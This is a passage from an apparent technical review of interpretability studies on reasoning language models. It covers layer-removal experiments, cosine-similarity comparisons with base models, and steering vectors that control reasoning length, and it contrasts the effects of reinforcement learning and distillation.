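To remove a layer, researchers pass its input on as its output. A layer normally adds its result $f_\ell(x_\ell)$ to the residual stream, so removing it amounts to setting that result to zero:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell) \quad\text{becomes}\quad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell.$$

The other layers still run, but the ones above work on a stream that lacks the missing layer's contribution.

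Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did this for every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, distilled by DeepSeek and trained with RLVR. Each version answered 1,000 GSM8K problems, the MATH500 problems and 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

Removing layer 23 of 28 reduced Qwen's maths accuracy the most. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18 of 32. Removing a critical layer cut maths accuracy by 60% to 80%, while the largest drops on trivia were 10% to 30%. The same layers were critical in all four versions and at every difficulty level of MATH500. Removing one of the lowest layers also ruined the scores, but this was because the model could no longer write coherent text.

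The critical layers are near the top of Qwen but in the middle of Llama. Other removal experiments roughly agree. The Qwen-based models in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* also depended most on late layers. Song and colleagues found that base and distilled Llama were both most sensitive to losing early and middle layers, where removing one layer could lower GSM8K accuracy by 60 percentage points or more. The distilled model was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers.

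### What the critical layers might do

In an example from Nepal and colleagues, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and the model has to work out how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, the base Qwen model still plans the solution correctly. It finds the pages per minute, divides 120 by that number and converts the result to hours. But it calculates 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, then converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 makes similar arithmetic mistakes, calculating 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

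These are only two examples, but in both the model can no longer do the arithmetic and still reasons step by step. The critical layers may therefore matter more for calculation than for checking or backtracking. Nepal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results can't show whether a distilled model without its critical layer still reasons at length.

The contrast with trivia may also have a simpler explanation, which is that a maths solution has many steps and one error can spoil the answer. If removing a layer makes each step wrong 5% of the time, a one-step answer is still right 95% of the time, but a 20-step answer is right only 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$). A layer could therefore look specialised for maths even if removing it does slight damage everywhere. This wouldn't explain why removing layer 23 does so much more damage than removing most other layers, but it could explain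 much of the gap between maths and trivia.

Nepal and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how the model represents tokens. They clustered the activations at each layer and compared the clusters with those after the first layer, which tend to group similar tokens, such as numbers. On maths text, the match fell sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, the regions that contain the critical layers, but it hardly fell on trivia. They suggest that these layers relate different kinds of token, but they call the analysis exploratory. It used a single prompt of 14 solved maths problems, and the models did not generate any text.

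*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examines long reasoning more directly by studying layer pruning, which removes layers to reduce the compute needed to run a model. It finds that removing even very few layers can destroy the benefit of thinking for longer. The pruned models got stuck in loops and reflected less on their work, but their scores on knowledge tasks held up. A small amount of fine-tuning repaired little of the damage. Long reasoning therefore seems to need more of the network intact than factual recall does, although small errors that build up over thousands of tokens could produce the same result.

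### A critical layer need not be a changed one

Layer 23 is already critical in the base Qwen model, before any reinforcement learning or distillation for reasoning, so its importance can't show where that training had its effect.

For example, suppose a model reasons at length whenever some quantity in the residual stream exceeds 1.05. In the base model, layer A adds 1 to this quantity and layer B adds nothing, so the total is too low. Training leaves layer A unchanged and makes layer B add 0.1, which raises the total to 1.1.

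| Experiment on the trained model | Total | Long reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | yes |
| Remove layer A | 0.1 | no |
| Remove layer B | 1.0 | no |
| Restore layer A's starting weights | 1.1 | yes |
| Restore layer B's starting weights | 1.0 | no |

Removal makes both layers look essential. Only restoring the starting weights reveals that training acted through layer B.

In real models, too, the layers that matter most are at a different depth from the layers where training works best. *Is One Layer Enough?* found that reinforcement learning on a single layer worked best in the middle of the Qwen models. However, Qwen2.5-7B's critical layer is about five-sixths of the way up.

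Nepal and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens structures from pretraining rather than creating new reasoning layers. Reinforcement learning moves the weights so little that the stability of the critical layers is unsurprising. Distillation is a better test because it moves the weights much further, and the distilled models' critical layers also stayed the same. But removing one layer at a time may not reveal a behaviour that training adds through small changes in many layers, because the same layers would remain critical and no single layer would be critical to the new behaviour.

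### How a change in one layer spreads upwards

Researchers can also compare a trained model's activations with those of its starting model on the same text. This shows where the two models process the text differently, but a difference at one layer can come from a weight change in a much earlier layer.

Suppose training changes only layer 3. From layer 4 upwards, both models have identical weights, but the trained model's stream differs by some amount $\delta$. Each unchanged layer then passes on the difference and adds its own response to it:

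$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell + \delta_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell).$$

The last two terms cancel only if the layer doesn't react to the difference. Otherwise the difference can grow, shrink or change direction in layers whose weights training did not change.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has two coordinates, with the values (1, 0) at every depth in the base model. Training makes layer 3 add 0.1 to the second coordinate. In both models, every later layer increases the second coordinate by 10%. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two models' streams, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

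| After layer | Trained model's stream | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0.10) | 0.995 |
| 13 | (1, 0.26) | 0.97 |
| 23 | (1, 0.67) | 0.83 |

Most of the fall in similarity happens far above layer 3, in layers whose weights are the same in both models. A researcher who saw only the last column would probably conclude that the weights changed near the top. A sudden drop at one layer also doesn't prove that its weights changed, because an unfamiliar input can greatly alter the output of an unchanged layer. To isolate the effect of a layer's own weights, a researcher can feed the same input to its old and new versions and compare the outputs.

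### Similarity to the base model by depth

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with its instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled versions, using 100 questions about medical procedure codes and 100 statements that contained the answers. For each text, it measured the cosine similarity between each version's last-token activation and the base model's at every layer. The first four columns below are for questions.

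| Version | Layers 1–21 | Layers 22–43 | Layers 44–64 | All layers | All layers, statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.982 | 0.942 | 0.923 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Distilled | 0.911 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.892 |

The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions stay close to the base model throughout, while the distilled version moves well away from it. This fits the weight measurements, in which distillation changed models far more than reinforcement learning did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either method. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues point out that released reasoning models may have gone through several kinds of training, so the 0.950 can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

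In the first two versions, similarity declines steadily with depth. Small changes of equal size in every layer could produce this pattern, because differences in each layer carry into the layers above. In the distilled version, similarity falls to its lowest value, 0.634, at layer 36 and then partly recovers, so its processing of these questions differs most from the base model's in the middle layers. Larger weight changes in the middle layers could explain this, as could changes in lower layers that the middle layers amplify and the upper layers partly cancel.

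The texts are also a poor test of long reasoning, because the models only read short questions and statements about medical codes and wrote nothing. Activations differed more on questions than on statements in all three versions, and Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues infer that training changes how models process questions more than it changes their stored facts. The difference could also arise because models start preparing a response at the last token of a question, and the versions have learned to respond in different ways.

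### Two bands that control the length of thinking

Steering vectors, which Sinii and colleagues trained to raise maths scores, can also change how long a model reasons. Two teams lengthened or shortened the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with vectors taken from activations, and they chose bands of layers that don't overlap.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, gave the model 200 GSM8K problems, each with a request for either detailed or concise reasoning. The activations for the two kinds of prompt became clearly separable around layer 8. The team interpreted the difference between them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. At layer 15, the difference most clearly matched words such as "detailed" in one direction and "concise" in the other.

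The team then looked at 535 points where the model was about to write "Wait". In layers 16 to 21, the logit lens gave high scores to words that change direction, such as "but", and words that sum up, such as "so". "Wait" became likely only in layers 22 to 27. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has 36 layers, the corresponding bands were 11 to 22, 23 to 27 and 28 to 35.

Adding the "detailed" direction in layers 8 to 15 made the distilled model's answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. Steering with this direction also shifted the later layers' balance between "but" and "so" and changed the probability of "Wait". Steering other layer groups of similar size had less effect, and extending the band to neighbouring layers made the text more likely to break down. The effects on "but", "so" and reflection words were similar on medical questions and when the team looked at "Hmm" instead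 of "Wait".

These interventions support the claim that layers 8 to 15 can influence the length of the model's reasoning. The late appearance of "Wait" is weaker evidence for a separate stage, because the top layers produce the next token, so any word the model is about to output tends to become readable there.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that the model's shortest answers to MATH500 problems tended to begin with "To" or "First", and its longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the first word to be "To" shortened answers by a factor of 5.4 on average across four benchmarks and kept about 60% of the original accuracy. The team used this method to collect fast and slow solutions to the same problems, compared activations a short way into each solution, and extracted the main direction that separated the two styles.

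They steered layers 19 to 27, which are the last ten layers except the final one. The table shows some of the results.

| Steering | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards slow thinking (strength 4) | 94.1% | 4,194 | 55.4% | 15,145 |
| None | 92.9% | 3,404 | 52.5% | 12,451 |
| Towards fast thinking (strength 8) | 89.4% | 2,233 | 53.3% | 8,736 |
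| Towards fast thinking (strength 16) | 81.1% | 1,411 | 41.7% | 6,233 |

The strongest steering shortened MATH500 answers by 59%, so the upper layers can control length too.

### Why the bands differ

Du and colleagues count layers from 0, while Lin and colleagues count from 1. When counted from 0, the upper band is layers 18 to 26, and two layers still separate it from the lower band.

More of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Du and colleagues took activations at the end of prompts with an instruction to give more or less detail, so their direction may represent that instruction about length. Lin and colleagues took activations from inside a solution, so their direction may represent the style of the text the model is writing. An instruction could affect lower layers than a writing style does.

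The teams also used different rules to choose their layers. The lower band begins where the two kinds of prompt first separate, although the separation continues almost to the top of the model. Lin and colleagues chose the upper band by finding layers where their direction separated fast and slow solutions almost perfectly, which were mostly late, and keeping those where steering had stable effects. A signal that enters the stream at layer 8 and persists could satisfy the first rule at layer 8 and the second at layer 25.

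Both bands can control length without contradiction, because steering layers 8 to 15 also changes the activations in every layer above. This doesn't explain why steering other groups of layers worked less well for Du and colleagues, probably because their vectors suit the lower layers. Steering both bands with both kinds of vector, at matched strengths, would settle this.

Neither team steered the model that distillation started from. An ordinary instruction-tuned model can also write more or less when asked, and it might have a similar direction in similar layers. So these experiments show which layers can be used to influence the length of reasoning in a distilled model, but not which layers distillation changed. In the 4-billion-parameter Thinking model, the control band starts at layer 11, close to layer 12, where the smallest blend with a thinking ratio of 100% starts. But Wu and colleagues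 only blended whole thirds of that model, so the match may be a coincidence.

Words like "Wait" are also an imperfect sign of reflection. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers about medical codes from the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. In 80% of them, the model used self-correcting phrases but never really gave up its first guess. So steering that makes "Wait" more likely may not produce more backtracking.

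### Steering a base model with learned reasoning directions

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) steered base models and compared reinforcement learning with distillation. They tested whether a base model already has the reasoning behaviours of its trained version and only needs to use them at the right time.

The researchers first used each trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. For each category, they then trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the token the trained model would write next.

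They then ran the two models side by side as a hybrid. When both models predicted the same next token, the hybrid output that token. When they disagreed, the trained model's activations determined the category, and the matching vector steered the base model. They measured recovery, the share of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that the hybrid closes. For example, on MATH500 the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the trained model 95.8%, so recovery was 20.7/34.7, or about 60%.

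Recovery averaged about 76% across four models trained with reinforcement learning, and the paper reports an average of 11% for distillation. The 11% includes QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Without it, the four purely distilled models average about 8.5%. The fairest comparison is between three models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar scores.

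| Trained model | Training | GSM8K recovery | MATH500 recovery | Recovery on 1,000 other maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The hybrid needed steering on about 12% of tokens for the first model and 22% to 29% for the other two. Venhoff and colleagues also ran controls on two of the reinforcement learning models, where the full method recovered about 77%. Choosing the category at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, so the vectors' content matters.

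They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, while distillation also teaches new behaviours or modifies existing ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could instead mean their method failed to find the right vectors.

The trained model also runs throughout, so the base model never has to determine on its own when to change course. If the trained model's output is already close to the base model's, a few vectors may be enough to cover the remaining differences. High recovery might then show only that reinforcement learning changed the output less, not that the base model already had the same behaviours available.

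The experiment also provides little evidence about very long answers, because Venhoff and colleagues report a limit of 2,048 tokens for every model. Lin and colleagues measured an average of 2,947 tokens for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH500, so that limit would cut off many of its usual answers. Yet the distilled model scored 97.5% in Venhoff and colleagues' test, above the 94.2% that Lin and colleagues measured with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Venhoff and colleagues don't explain how the model scored so well within the shorter limit.

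### What steering adds to the weight comparisons

Adding a few steering vectors at the right times to a model with its starting weights can reproduce much of the gain from reinforcement learning. The same method mostly fails to reproduce the gain from distillation, even when the starting model and final scores are nearly the same. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning changes the weights less than distillation only because of learning rates and rounding.

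The hybrid keeps the base model's weights in every layer, so much of the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't require new weights in the upper layers, as long as the right signal reaches them from below. But the trained model determines the timing of that signal, and its weights may have changed at any depth, so the experiment can't show which band of layers produces the gain.

Venhoff and colleagues applied all their vectors at about 37% of each model's depth because earlier work had found steering most effective there. In a 28-layer model that is around layer 10, inside the band that Du and colleagues found. But Venhoff and colleagues didn't try other depths, and their success at this one doesn't show that it is special, since the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained helped at most layers.
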